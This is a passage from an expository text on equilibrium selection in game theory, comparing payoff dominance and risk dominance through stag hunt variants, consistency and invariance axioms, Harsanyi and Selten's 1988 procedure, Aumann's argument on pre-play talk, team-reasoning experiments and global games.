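The last number in each cell is player 3's payoff. Only players 1 and 2 decide in the subgame, and both prefer (b, b), where each gets 3, to (a, a), where each gets 2. Payoff dominance therefore selects (b, b) there, and subgame consistency requires the same choice in the whole game. Player 3 would get 0 by continuing, so player 3 stops and everyone gets 1.

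The whole game has another equilibrium, in which player 3 continues, the others play a, and all three players get 2. Payoff dominance excludes the first equilibrium in the whole game and the second in the subgame, so no rule can satisfy both payoff dominance and subgame consistency. The argument uses only one game and its subgame, and does not use best-reply invariance.

One could try to avoid this problem by counting player 3's payoff in the subgame. Player 3 gets 2 from (a, a) and 0 from (b, b), so neither equilibrium would then be better for everyone. But this would make a game's solution depend on the payoffs of someone who makes no decision in it. It may not help player 3 either, because a rule that falls back on risk dominance still selects (b, b), whose product of deviation losses is 9, compared with 4 for (a, a).

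Harsanyi and Selten knew of this tension. Their theory solves the cells before it compares equilibria, so it applies payoff dominance only to the pieces and accepts the outcome in which everyone gets 1. This restriction removes the conflict with subgame consistency, but the conflict with best-reply invariance remains because the stag hunt cannot be divided into smaller pieces.

I think the restriction is hard to avoid for anyone who finds payoff dominance convincing in the stag hunt. The argument there is that both hunters can see that one equilibrium is better for them, and players 1 and 2 are in the same position once player 3 has continued. Van Damme makes the same point about a version in which all three move at once. After everyone agrees on the equilibrium worth 2 to each player, players 1 and 2 could meet in secret and arrange to play b. Both would gain, and neither would then have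 a reason to back out.

Bernheim and colleagues proposed coalition-proof equilibrium to deal with such side agreements. It rules out an equilibrium if some group would gain by deviating together and no smaller part of that group would then want to deviate further. The equilibrium worth 2 to everyone is therefore not coalition-proof. But a game with more than two players may have no coalition-proof equilibrium, and even if it has one, another equilibrium may be better for everyone.

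### Two descriptions of one game

In the battle of the sexes with an outside option, leaving gives the first player 2 and her partner 0. Here is the normal form:

| | yield | insist |
|---|---|---|
| **leave** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **stay and insist** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **stay and yield** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Harsanyi and Selten's axioms solve this game in two steps. The solution of the battle is again the mixed equilibrium. If he insists with probability 3/4, insisting gives her 3 × 1/4 and yielding gives her 1 × 3/4, so both are worth 3/4. Replacing the battle by 3/4 for each player makes leaving the better choice. (Van Damme's survey prints the weights the other way round. If he insisted with probability 1/4, she would get 2.25 from insisting and 0.25 from yielding, so she would not mix, and she would rather stay than leave.)

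Under their theory, he cannot infer from her staying that she intends to insist. That inference is an example of forward induction, the principle that a player should interpret an opponent's earlier moves, where possible, as part of a rational plan for the whole game. If he follows this principle, he yields, so she stays and gets 3.

Tests based on small mistakes do not require this inference. Consider the equilibrium in which she leaves and he would have insisted had she stayed. It passes the test of Myerson's proper equilibrium, which assumes that players make a mistake much less often if it lowers their payoff more. Against a partner who insists, she gets more from staying and yielding than from staying and insisting, so he may treat staying and yielding as the likelier mistake and keep insisting.

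Kohlberg and Mertens reach the forward-induction answer from an invariance axiom. A player can always toss a coin to choose among her plans, so listing the coin toss as a separate plan gives her no new possibilities. The reduced normal form deletes every plan that is equivalent to a mixture of other plans, and their axiom requires two games with the same reduced normal form to have the same solutions. Like the other invariance axioms, it makes the solutions independent of part of the game's description, in this case the order of moves.

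Suppose we add a plan in which she leaves with probability 3/4 and otherwise stays and insists. This plan gives her 2.25 and him 0.25 if he yields, and her 1.5 and him 0 if he insists. We can now describe the game as one in which she first decides whether to leave outright. If she does not, she chooses between insisting, yielding and the new plan, while he chooses between yielding and insisting. In this subgame, the new plan is better for her than yielding whatever he does, because 2.25 is more than 0 and 1.5 is more than 1. She therefore never yields. His only best reply is then to yield, so she insists and gets 3.

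A rule that satisfies subgame consistency must choose this equilibrium in the new description, since it is the only one in the subgame. By invariance, the rule must make the same choice in the original description, which means that she insists and he yields in the battle of the sexes. By subgame consistency, the rule must then choose the same equilibrium when the players face the battle of the sexes alone.

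If he has the outside option instead, then by the same argument he must insist and she must yield. So no rule that selects a single equilibrium can satisfy both subgame consistency and invariance to the reduced normal form. The proof requires neither identical treatment of players in identical positions nor payoff dominance.

Defenders of invariance argue that adding an unnecessary coin toss to a game's presentation should not change what rational people do. A defender of subgame consistency can reply that the partner knows different things in the two presentations. In the original game he decides after learning that she has stayed, whereas in the other he knows only that she did not leave outright, and the coin may still take her out of the game.

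Forward induction can also give a player surprising power when she has no outside option. Suppose she can publicly destroy 1 unit of her own payoff before the battle. Destroying it and then yielding would give her at most 0, whereas she can guarantee 3/4 by destroying nothing and insisting with probability 1/4. So if she does destroy it, he should expect her to insist and should therefore yield, which gives her 2. But then destroying nothing and yielding, which gives her at most 1, is no longer reasonable either. He should therefore yield even if she destroys nothing, and she gets 3. Under Harsanyi and Selten's axioms, the opportunity to destroy the unit has no effect. The battle is worth 3/4 to her if she destroys nothing and −1/4 if she destroys the unit, so she destroys nothing and gets 3/4.

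### Why Kohlberg and Mertens accept sets

Kohlberg and Mertens kept invariance and gave up the requirement that a theory name a single equilibrium. Van Damme illustrates the need for this with a game whose outcome nobody disputes:

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| **leave** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **stay, left** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **stay, right** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The first player leaves, because staying gives her at most 1. It is harder to say what the second player should do if she stays. Backward induction says that he should choose left and right with equal probability, as in any game where one player wants to match and the other wants to differ. Both of her plans for staying are worse than leaving, so we may also delete them. If we delete "stay, left" first, she can stay only by choosing right, and he should choose left. If we delete "stay, right" first, he should choose right. Hillas and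 Kohlberg also warn that the result of removing weakly dominated strategies depends on the order of removal.

Adding coin tosses produces still more recommendations. If we add a plan that leaves with probability 1/5 and otherwise stays and chooses left, then by backward induction the second player should choose left with probability 1/3. Other coin tosses lead to other probabilities, covering nearly everything from 0 to 1. Any single recommendation would therefore depend on how we present the game. Kohlberg and Mertens accept the whole set. This leaves the second player's behaviour open in a situation that no rational opponent would bring about, but every recommendation in the set gives the same outcome.

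The 1988 theory does give him a single recommendation, but it depends on such details. If we list "stay, left" twice, uniform mistakes make it twice as likely as "stay, right", and the theory's recommendation is to choose right. Listing "stay, right" twice instead reverses the recommendation. Van Damme also reports an example in which such mistakes lead the theory to a solution that uses a dominated strategy.

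In the dollar game, the solution set has to include more than the backward-induction equilibrium. If the second player always took the $2, the first player would do worse by leaving the first dollar and planning to take the $4 than by taking the first dollar. Kohlberg and Mertens let us delete any strategy that is not a best reply to the solution. Once that plan is deleted, she can leave the first dollar only if she also leaves the $4. He then prefers the final $3 to the $2, so both leave the money and get $3 each. To keep the plan from being deleted, the solution must also include the possibility that he leaves the $2 with probability 1/4. Her plan then has an expected payoff of 4 × 1/4 = 1, the same as taking the first dollar.

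Kohlberg and Mertens suggest that a solution should be a connected set of equilibria, meaning one without gaps. Except for some exceptional payoffs, all the equilibria in such a set lead to the same outcome, so each solution still makes a definite prediction. Govindan and Wilson (2006), in *Sufficient conditions for stable equilibria*, illustrate how a set can be robust when none of its members is. In their example, a game has a line of equilibria. A small change to the game in one direction leaves equilibria only near one end of the line, and a small change in the other direction leaves them only near the other end. The line as a whole survives both changes, although no single point on it does.

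They prove that this kind of robustness follows from two axioms, invariance to adding mixtures as explicit strategies and a strong form of backward induction that must hold for every pattern of small mistakes. Any set that satisfies both is stable, meaning that every game obtained by making the players tremble slightly has an equilibrium near the set. Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, derive a similar result for any number of players from backward induction and invariance to adding irrelevant strategies or irrelevant players.

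These axioms rule out many equilibria in games with several stages, but they do not select between the strict equilibria of the stag hunt, because each is stable on its own. In the battle of the sexes, even the mixed equilibrium forms a stable set. Selecting one equilibrium in these games requires context, such as an outside option.

In the stag hunt, a hunter who keeps the spear and then hunts hares gets at most 3, so by refusing to sell it for 3.5 he reveals that he intends to hunt the stag. Forward induction therefore leads both hunters to the a-equilibrium, where each gets 4. Under a rule that satisfies subgame consistency and chooses b in the stag hunt, he sells the spear and gets 3.5, while his partner gets 3.

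### Holding some of the players fixed

Truncation consistency fixes the members of a cell at their solution and applies the rule to the remaining players. Reduced-game consistency extends this to any group of players, whether or not it is a cell. If some players in a game commit to the strategies the rule chose for them, the rule must choose the same strategies for the others in the remaining game as it did in the original game.

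*The Consistency Principle for Games in Strategic Forms* (Peleg and Tijs, 1996) combines this axiom with two others. One-person rationality requires that in a single-player game, the solutions are all the actions that maximise the player's payoff. Converse consistency requires that if a combination of strategies is a solution of every reduced game, it is a solution of the whole game. Peleg and Tijs prove that the only solution concept with all three properties is the one that returns every Nash equilibrium.

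If we fix every player but one at their solution strategies, the remaining player faces a one-person game and must maximise their payoff. Every solution is therefore an equilibrium. Converse consistency ensures that the solutions include every equilibrium.

Dropping converse consistency does not make room for selection. Norde, Potters and colleagues (1996) prove in *Equilibrium Selection and Consistency* that a solution concept cannot leave out any equilibrium if it satisfies one-person rationality and reduced-game consistency and gives every finite game at least one solution in mixed strategies. They also prove this for games with continuous strategies and suitably curved payoffs.

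We can illustrate their result by adding a trader to the stag hunt. She can stay at home, which is worth 1/2 to her, or visit the valley. If she visits, she earns 1 from each hunter who goes after the stag, and each hunter who goes after hares gets 3 more than usual. All three choose at the same time. If she stays at home, the hunters face the ordinary stag hunt.

This game has only one equilibrium, in which both hunters go after hares and the trader stays at home. The trader's visits make hares more attractive, so a hunter is willing to go after the stag only if his partner does so with probability at least 2/3. But then the trader expects at least 2/3 from visiting, which is more than 1/2, so she visits for certain. Hares are then the best choice whatever the partner does, so neither hunter goes after the stag in equilibrium. Any rule must therefore choose the hare equilibrium. Fixing the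 trader at home leaves the stag hunt, and reduced-game consistency requires the rule to choose b there.

Now suppose her effect is reversed, so that when she visits she earns 1 from each *hare* hunter and each *stag* hunter gets 3 more than usual. A hunter is willing to go after hares only if his partner does so with probability at least 1/3, so if either ever goes after hares, both must do so with at least that probability. She would then expect at least 2/3 from visiting and would visit for certain, which would make the stag the best choice for both hunters. The only equilibrium therefore has both hunters going after the stag while she stays at home. Fixing her at home leaves the same stag hunt as before, but this time the rule must choose a.

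| Trader's effect when she visits | Only equilibrium | Required choice once she is fixed at home |
|---|---|---|
| favours hares, earns from stag hunters | both play b, she stays at home | b |
| favours the stag, earns from hare hunters | both play a, she stays at home | a |

No rule that selects a single equilibrium can satisfy reduced-game consistency on a class that contains these games. Payoff dominance violates it in the first game and risk dominance violates it in the second, so the axiom does not favor either criterion. Cell consistency avoids this contradiction because the trader's visits change the hunters' thresholds, so the hunters do not form a cell.

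It is also doubtful that a rule should satisfy the axiom. In the game with the trader, both hunters choose as they do because she could visit, although she never does. If her choice is fixed at staying home, that reason disappears, and the hunters have a choice between equilibria that they did not have before.

Here too, one response is to let solutions be sets. *The consistency principle for set-valued solutions and a new direction* (2001) extends the axiom to solutions that assign each player a set of strategies. It reports that these solutions can have desirable properties that solutions consisting of a single strategy combination lack.

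Other axioms, which keep the set of players fixed, lead to the same obstacle. *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium* (Crescenzi, 2026) characterises Nash equilibrium by four such axioms. Two concern dominance. A combination of dominant strategies must be a solution, and removing strictly dominated strategies must not change the solutions. The other two come from the theory of individual choice. A solution must remain one when other strategies are removed, and a combination that solves two games must also solve the merged game, in which each player has the strategies from both.

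The merging condition and the dominant-strategy condition are enough to rule out selection in the stag hunt. Suppose the row hunter can choose but the column hunter can only play a. The row hunter's dominant strategy is then a, so (a, a) is a solution. It is also a solution if the column hunter can choose but the row hunter can only play a. Merging these two games gives the stag hunt, so (a, a) must be a solution there. The same argument with the hunters fixed at b makes (b, b) a solution too. Crescenzi proves more generally that any concept that leaves out some equilibria violates one of these two conditions.

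The merging condition is the weak point for equilibrium selection. Each smaller game shows whether one hunter wants to deviate from an equilibrium on their own. Neither game contains both strict equilibria, so neither can show which equilibrium is better or safer.

As Crescenzi notes, Brandl and Brandt's 2024 axiomatisation instead links games with the same strategies but different payoffs. Under one of its axioms, a combination of strategies that solves two games must also solve their average. Together with conditions on dominant and duplicate actions, this axiom again leaves only the solution concept that returns every Nash equilibrium.

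Rules based on payoff dominance or risk dominance violate the averaging axiom, even though averaging sounds harmless, since a player who does not know which of two games is being played faces their average. Suppose two business partners must name the same contract to get anything. Contract A gives each of them 3. Contract B gives them 8 and 1 in one market and 1 and 8 in the other. In each market, neither contract is better for both partners, and risk dominance selects A because 3 × 3 is more than 8 × 1. If the partners must choose before a fair coin decides the market, A still gives each of them 3, but B gives each an expected 4.5, so payoff dominance and risk dominance both select B. A rule that obeyed the axiom and chose A in both markets would have to choose A here too, which would give each partner 1.5 less than B would in expectation.

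## Why Harsanyi and Selten put payoff dominance first

Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance even though it conflicts with best-reply invariance, with the averaging axiom and, unless one applies it only to the smallest pieces of a game, with subgame consistency. In their 1988 theory, payoff dominance eliminates equilibria from a short list near the end of a long procedure, so its effect depends on how the earlier steps produce that list.

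### The 1988 procedure

In van Damme's summary, the procedure has these steps:

1. *Perturb the game.* Let every agent make small random mistakes, as before, and apply the remaining steps to the game with mistakes.
2. *Decompose it.* Divide the game into its smallest cells and solve each one separately.
3. *Reduce it.* Remove inferior actions. An action is inferior if some other action is a best reply to all the beliefs that make the first one a best reply, and to further beliefs as well. Then merge duplicate actions into one action that plays each of them with equal probability.
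4. *List the candidates.* A formation is a set of actions for each player that contains all best replies to beliefs confined to the set. In each of the smallest formations, the tracing procedure starts from equal probabilities and arrives at one equilibrium, which becomes a candidate.
5. *Eliminate candidates.* Compare them in pairs by payoff dominance, and use risk dominance only if neither payoff-dominates the other. Keep the least dominated candidates and repeat until the list stops shrinking. If several remain, replace them with the equilibrium that the tracing procedure reaches from their average, and compare it with the candidates eliminated in the last round.

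If a step makes an earlier one possible again, the procedure returns to that earlier step. For example, removing an action may allow a further division into cells.

Suppose the row hunter in the stag hunt has a third action, which is to toss a coin between a and b. The coin toss is a best reply only if his partner plays a with probability exactly 2/3. Both a and b are best replies to that belief and to many others. The coin toss is therefore inferior, and the third step removes it.

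The next table shows the results of applying the procedure to the original stag hunt and to the altered one, in which each hunter loses 3 whenever his partner plays a. The probability of choosing each action by mistake is 1%.

| | Original stag hunt | Altered stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Each hunter's payoff if both intend a | 3.95 | 0.98 |
| Each hunter's payoff if both intend b | 1.99 | 1.96 |
| Smallest cell | the whole game | the whole game |
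| Inferior or duplicate actions | none | none |
| Candidates | both play a; both play b | both play a; both play b |
| Eliminated by payoff dominance | both play b | both play a |
| Solution | both play a | both play b |

The two games yield the same list of candidates because they have the same best replies. The payoff comparison then eliminates a different candidate in each. Without that comparison, risk dominance would select b in both games. Van Damme therefore attributes the theory's violation of best-reply invariance to its use of payoff comparisons.

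Duplicating an action can also change the solution, as it did in the game where the second player guesses left or right. The third step merges duplicates, but this does not undo the first step, which has already given each copy its own chance of being chosen by mistake. Removing the payoff comparison would not fix this. Best-reply invariance doesn't cover the problem either, since it applies only when comparing games with the same actions.

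Payoff dominance can eliminate an equilibrium only while a better one is also a candidate. In the battle of the sexes, the candidates are the two strict equilibria. Neither dominates the other in payoffs or in risk, so the theory replaces both with the mixed equilibrium. Both players would do better in either strict equilibrium, but payoff dominance cannot eliminate the mixed one because the strict equilibria are no longer candidates.

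In other games, the replacement step leads to a sensible compromise. Suppose two players each pick one of three options and get nothing unless they pick the same one. Matching on the first or second option gives each player 10, and matching on the third gives each 9. The theory starts with all three ways of matching as candidates and eliminates the third because the other two give both players more. Only their names distinguish the remaining two, so the theory replaces them with the equilibrium in which each player picks each of the first two options with probability 1/2. This is worth only 5 to each player, because they match half the time. The theory then compares this equilibrium with the eliminated candidate and selects the third option, since 9 is more than 5.

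The solution depends heavily on the list of candidates, so it can jump when a small change in a game adds one. Van Damme describes an example from his work with Güth, in which workers can acquire education to show employers that they are productive. When few workers are unproductive, the only candidate is an equilibrium in which productive workers do not set themselves apart. Above a certain share of unproductive workers, an equilibrium in which productive workers do set themselves apart also becomes a candidate, and it is selected by risk dominance, with payoff dominance playing no part.

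### Collective rationality

Harsanyi and Selten discussed the choice between the two criteria at length, using Aumann's version of the stag hunt. Gold and Colman (2018) reproduce its payoffs in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*. Each player gets 9 if both play a and 7 if both play b. If they choose differently, the one who plays b gets 8 and the other gets 0. A player loses 1 by deviating alone from the a-equilibrium and 7 by deviating alone from the b-equilibrium, so a is a best reply only if the player is at least 7/8 sure that the other will play a. The product of the two players' deviation losses is 1 at the a-equilibrium and 49 at the b-equilibrium. Harsanyi and Selten still chose the a-equilibrium, which gives each player 2 more than the b-equilibrium.

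Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, point out that Harsanyi and Selten give payoff dominance absolute priority in two-player, two-action games with two strict equilibria, however risky the payoff-dominant equilibrium is. Suppose two hunters each choose between hares, which always yield 2, and a stag, which yields 2.01 if both go after it and nothing otherwise. A hunter should then choose the stag only if he is more than 99.5% sure that his partner will too, but the theory still recommends the stag.

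Risk dominance represents the reasoning of individuals who do not know which of two equilibria to expect. In Gold and Colman's summary of Harsanyi and Selten's position, risk matters only when players are uncertain about each other's choices, and when one outcome is best for everybody, it is obvious what they should do. Van Damme describes this as the assumption that rational players can rely on collective rationality.

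The argument is stronger if we also accept the postulate of uniqueness. If both hunters know the theory and know that the other will follow it, each can predict the other's choice. Following the theory is then safe whichever strict equilibrium it recommends. Risk dominance measures an uncertainty that exists only until the theory makes a recommendation, so this uncertainty seems a poor reason to recommend an equilibrium worth 2 to each hunter over one worth 4.

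The weak step in the argument is from "better for both" to "obvious". Each hunter has a reason to play a only if he expects the other to, and the other is in the same position. The problem remains even when aiming for the higher payoff is no riskier. In the Hi-Lo game, two players each choose "high" or "low" and get 2 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing otherwise. Gold and Colman report that virtually everyone chooses high, but the standard assumptions about rational players do not imply that they should.

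Harsanyi and Selten did not claim to have derived payoff dominance from those assumptions. In the book's postscript, they write that players cannot in general be expected to achieve it unless from the start "payoff dominance is part of the rationality concept they are using". They add that free communication may not be enough. Anyone who thinks payoff dominance is essential to rationality therefore has to make it an axiom. According to Gold and Colman, Harsanyi and Selten considered this an unsatisfactory and temporary solution.

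The same book uses best-reply invariance as an axiom, but only to characterise risk dominance. This is consistent if best replies contain everything relevant to an individual's uncertainty but omit something relevant to a choice the players make together. The axiom's appeal in the theory of risk dominance therefore does not show that the complete solution should satisfy it.

### Why a promise may carry no information

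Communication before the game is a possible but disputed justification for payoff dominance. Two hunters could agree the evening before to go after the stag, and each would then keep the agreement because he expects the other to keep it. Aumann published an argument against this justification in 1990, but Harsanyi and Selten already knew the argument and discuss it in their postscript.

In the original stag hunt, a hunter who intends to play a (hunt the stag) gains 4 if his partner plays a instead of b (hunt hares). A hunter who intends to play b gains 1 from the same change, because he then has the hares to himself. Either way, he wants his partner to hunt the stag, so he has a reason to promise that he will hunt it too. The partner knows this, so he learns nothing from the promise about what the hunter will do, and if he was going to hunt hares, he still should.

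This argument depends on payoffs that best-reply invariance ignores. If each hunter loses t whenever his partner plays a, best replies stay the same for every t, but a hunter's interest in what his partner does changes:

| t | Gain from partner's switch to a, if the hunter plays a | Gain from partner's switch to a, if the hunter plays b | Better strict equilibrium for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | a |
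| 1 | 3 | 0 | a |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | a |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | b |

At t = 1.5, a hunter who intends to hunt hares gets 2 if his partner also hunts hares and only 1.5 if his partner hunts the stag. He therefore has no reason to promise that he will play a, so a partner who hears this promise can believe it. The a-equilibrium is better for both, with 2.5 each instead of 2. The hunters can therefore reach it by talking beforehand in this game, but not in the original one if Aumann is right. A rule that satisfies best-reply invariance has to make the same choice in both games.

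Clark and colleagues tested Aumann's argument with 160 subjects in Manchester. In both games, two players each chose between a risky and a safe action, and both did best if both took the risk. In one game, the safe action paid the same whatever the other player did, as in the stag hunt with t = 1. In the other, it paid more if the other player took the risk, as in the original stag hunt. Each subject played one of the games for ten rounds, with a different opponent each round. In half the sessions, both players first announced which action they intended to choose, but the announcements were not binding.

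| | Safe action pays a fixed amount | Safe action pays more if the other takes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both took the risk, without announcements | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both took the risk, with announcements | 70% | 18.5% |
| Choices differed, without announcements | 30% | 27% |
| Choices differed, with announcements | 13.5% | 47% |
| Took the risk after announcing it | 87% | 45% |
| Took the risk after both had announced it | over 96% | under 50% |

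Subjects announced the risky action about equally often in the two games, but they were much less likely to keep their word in the game Aumann's argument applies to. Talk still raised the share of risky choices in that game from 19% to 42%, and it also made the two players' choices more likely to differ. Aumann was right about which payoffs make promises unreliable, but his conclusion that talk changes nothing is too strong as a prediction about people.

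Clark and colleagues also report that the economist Joseph Farrell, in reply, found the argument compelling if players decide what to do before they decide what to say, but much less clear if they speak first. A hunter who has promised to play a, and expects his partner to believe him, does best to keep the promise, because he gets 4 by keeping it and 3 by breaking it. Farrell and Matthew Rabin later wrote that they saw the force of Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would still do a good deal to bring about the stag hunt.

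Even if Aumann's argument is right, it does not show that payoff dominance is wrong as an axiom. The argument applies to a hunter who suspects his partner may be planning to play b. If both hunters accept a theory that recommends a, and each knows the other accepts it, neither has this suspicion, so they do not need promises. The argument shows that talk cannot create trust between players who lack it. Harsanyi and Selten took this as a reason to include payoff dominance in their concept of rationality from the start.

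### Harsanyi's reversal

Seven years later, Harsanyi gave up payoff dominance. Gold and Colman, citing a footnote in his 1995 article, report that Aumann's argument had convinced him. Pulford, Colman and Lawrence (2014), in *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games*, say more generally that after considering the stag hunt further, he accepted that the principle does not give players a reason for their choice.

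Harsanyi (1995), in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, measures the strength of each player's incentive to use each strategy. He uses these measures to estimate a theoretical probability that each Nash equilibrium will be the outcome, and selects the most probable one. Van Damme describes this as a search for the least risky equilibrium, made by comparing all the equilibria at once without using payoff comparisons between them.

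The deviation losses are the same in both stag hunts, so a theory that measures incentives by these losses must select the same equilibrium in both. The natural choice is b, because a hunter has a stronger incentive to stay there. However, more than one equilibrium can have the highest probability. In the game where matching is worth 10, 10 or 9, the two equilibria worth 10 must have the same probability if names do not matter.

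Aumann's argument alone does not justify the reversal, because Harsanyi and Selten had already accepted that talk may not lead players to the payoff-dominant equilibrium. The reversal also requires the premise that a principle of rationality must give each individual player a reason to act on it. According to Pulford and colleagues, payoff dominance does not give players such a reason.

Risk dominance does not clearly meet this standard either, because it starts by assuming that every probability of the two equilibria is equally likely. Gold and Colman reject a similar argument for choosing high in the Hi-Lo game, which assumes that the other player is equally likely to choose high or low. The other player can reason the same way and will then choose high for certain, which contradicts that assumption. The 1988 theory's tracing procedure partly answers this objection, because players revise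 their initial beliefs until these are consistent with their plans. But the equilibrium they reach still depends on their initial beliefs.

### Reasoning as a team

Team reasoning is the most developed attempt to give players the missing reason to choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium. In this theory, developed by Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach, a player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what I expect the others to do?" As Gold and Colman describe it, each player looks for the combination of actions that is best for the group and, if there is exactly one, plays their part in it. In the stag hunt, the best combination is for both to play a, so each hunter who reasons this way, and knows that the other does too, hunts the stag.

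Caring about the other player is not enough to explain payoff dominance. Gold and Colman consider players who maximise λ times their own payoff plus 1 − λ times the other's. In the altered stag hunt, the hunters' payoffs are always equal, so this weighting leaves them unchanged. In the original stag hunt with λ = 1/2, both hunters get 4 if they play a, 2 if they play b, and 1.5 if they choose differently. A hunter should then play a if his partner does so with probability above 1/6, which makes the a-equilibrium risk-dominant as well. But both hunting hares is still an equilibrium, so the hunters still have to choose between the two. Colman (2007) concludes that even a game theory that allows for concern for others cannot adequately model payoff dominance without changing either who the agent is or what rationality means.

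Team reasoning does not fit easily into Harsanyi and Selten's theory because it can recommend combinations of actions that are not equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, a team cooperates, although either player would gain by defecting alone. Recommending cooperation there violates the postulate that a recommendation must be self-enforcing. Anyone who uses team reasoning to defend payoff dominance within their theory has to let the team choose only among equilibria, and explain why it should accept that restriction.

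The theory also needs a measure of what is good for the group. If this is the sum of the players' payoffs, the result can depend on the units used for each player. This problem doesn't arise in the stag hunt because each hunter does best when both play a, so any measure that increases with both payoffs selects that outcome. In games where the players disagree about which equilibrium is best, the team has to compare one player's gain with another's loss, which payoff dominance never requires.

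Gold and Colman see large and probably insuperable problems with any attempt to prove that rationality requires a player to think as a member of the group, and they look to morality for a reason instead. If they are right, team reasoning shows that a is rational for players who already see themselves as a team, but not that every rational player must choose it.

Pulford and colleagues object that team reasoning gives up the principle that individuals choose what is best for themselves. In their alternative, each player chooses as though the other would foresee the choice and make the best reply to it. A hunter in the original stag hunt then expects 4 from a and 2 from b, so he plays a. In the altered one he expects 1 from a and 2 from b, so he plays b. This reasoning agrees with payoff dominance and violates best-reply invariance. But the hunters choose at the same time, so neither can reply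 to the other. Pulford and colleagues present the assumption as a rule of thumb that people may use even if they don't believe it, so it explains behaviour better than it justifies it.

### An experiment on team reasoning

Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, investigated when people reason as a team. They had 126 students in Trento play 18 games without learning any results until the end. In each game, two players saw three circles that showed what each of them would get, and they got nothing unless both chose the same circle. Two of the circles offered the same pair of payoffs, but swapped between the players. In one game, the first circle gave one player €10 and the other €9, the second reversed these amounts, and the third gave the first player €8 and the other €7.

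The players had no good way to agree on one of the mirrored circles. If each picked one at random, they would match half the time and get an average of €4.75 each. The best plan for the team was therefore to choose the third circle, although both players would get more from matching on either of the others. Team reasoning recommended the third circle in all 18 games.

Faillo and colleagues compared this prediction with level-k theory, which assumes that people reason only a few steps ahead. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to someone who picks at random, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on. In the example, a level-1 player chooses whichever circle offers them €10, and no player at level 1 or higher chooses the third.

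The share of subjects who chose the third circle ranged from 1.6%, in the example, to 96.8%. In 11 games it was higher than the one third expected from random choice, as team reasoning predicts, and in the other seven it was lower. Level-k theory predicted the correct side of one third in 12 games. In the nine games where the theories made opposite predictions, which are more informative, team reasoning was right in four and level-k theory in five.

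Subjects were more likely to choose the third circle if it paid both players the same amount. They were less likely to choose it if each of the other circles was better for at least one player and worse for neither. All ten comparisons designed to test these two effects went in the expected direction, nine of them significantly. The degree of inequality also mattered when all three circles paid the players unequally. In one such game, where the third circle was the least unequal, 69% of subjects chose it, compared with 19.8% in another where it was the most unequal.

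The 18 games included the one where matching is worth 10, 10 or 9. The 1988 procedure selects the option worth 9, but fewer than a third of the subjects chose it. People may miss this solution because they first have to see that they can't reliably coordinate on either of the options worth 10.

These results weaken the attempt to base payoff dominance on team reasoning, because an axiom has to hold in every game in its class, and most subjects acted like team members in only some games. They do not refute payoff dominance as a claim about perfectly rational players. The experiment also cannot show whether team reasoning overcomes risk, because a player who failed to match always got nothing, so no choice was safe. *To Catch a Stag* (Jagau 2024) separated the two criteria experimentally and found that each had its own significant effect on people's choices.

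### What each side has to assume

Anyone who defends *b* in the original stag hunt must assume that only individual incentives may determine what rational players expect of each other. Aumann's argument does not establish this, since it concerns what promises can achieve between players who do not yet trust each other. Anyone who defends *a* must assume that the players can treat choosing an equilibrium as a joint decision, and that each can count on the other to do so.

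How much the hunters have to count on each other depends on what they do when they don't follow the theory. Suppose a hunter's partner follows it with probability r and otherwise tosses a coin. If the theory recommends a, the hunter should follow it only when r is above 1/3. If the partner hunts hares whenever he doesn't follow the theory, r has to be above 2/3. In both cases, the hunter should follow a recommendation of b whatever r is. In Aumann's version of the game, he should follow a recommendation of a only when r is above 3/4, even if his partner otherwise tosses a coin.

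In arguing for a unique prediction, Nash assumed that all players know the theory and can use it to predict each other, so r is 1. Harsanyi and Selten made the same assumption, under which the hunters can safely follow a recommendation of a. Their 1988 ranking therefore fits the purpose of their theory better than Harsanyi's 1995 ranking. The later ranking is easier to defend as advice to players who are not sure that they share a theory, but the case for requiring a unique answer is also weaker for such players.

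## What learning processes and laboratory subjects select

Players who do not share a theory must form their expectations from other things, such as rough information about the payoffs or what other people did last time. For each such process, we can ask whether it leads to the same equilibrium in the original stag hunt and in the altered one, where each hunter loses 3 whenever his partner plays a. The two games have the same best replies, so a process that leads to different equilibria in them must depend on something that best-reply invariance requires a selection rule to ignore.

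### Payoffs seen with slight noise

Carlsson and van Damme studied players who know only approximately which game they are playing. Van Damme works through an example of such a global game, in which the value of hares depends on a number x:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 4, 4 | 0, x + 1 |
| **b** | x + 1, 0 | x, x |

At x = 2, this is the original stag hunt. Whatever his partner does, a hunter should go for the stag if x is below 0 and for hares if x is above 3. Between 0 and 3, the game has two strict equilibria. The value of x is drawn uniformly from −1 to 4, and each hunter observes it with his own small random error of at most ε in either direction.

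Suppose a hunter observes the value y and believes his partner plays a with probability p. His expected payoff is 4p from a and p + y from b, so a is better when 3p is greater than y. He cannot tell whether his partner observed a higher or lower value than he did, so he gives each a probability of 1/2.

A hunter who observes a value below 0 plays a. A partner who observes a value just above 0 believes that the first hunter plays a with a probability of almost 1/2 or more. 3p is then much greater than the value he observed, so he plays a too. Each hunter can now count on the other to play a over a wider range of observations, which widens the range again. If ε is 0.1, the upper end of the range moves from 0 to 0.14, then to 0.26 and 0.36, and continues to rise.

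The range must reach 3/2. A hunter whose observation is at its upper end believes with probability at least 1/2 that his partner observed a lower value and so plays a. If the upper end were below 3/2, he would strictly prefer a, and the range would extend further. The same reasoning, starting from hunters who observe values above 3 and play b, shows that hunters play b at every observation above 3/2. Each hunter therefore plays a if he observes less than 3/2 and b if he observes more, however small ε is.

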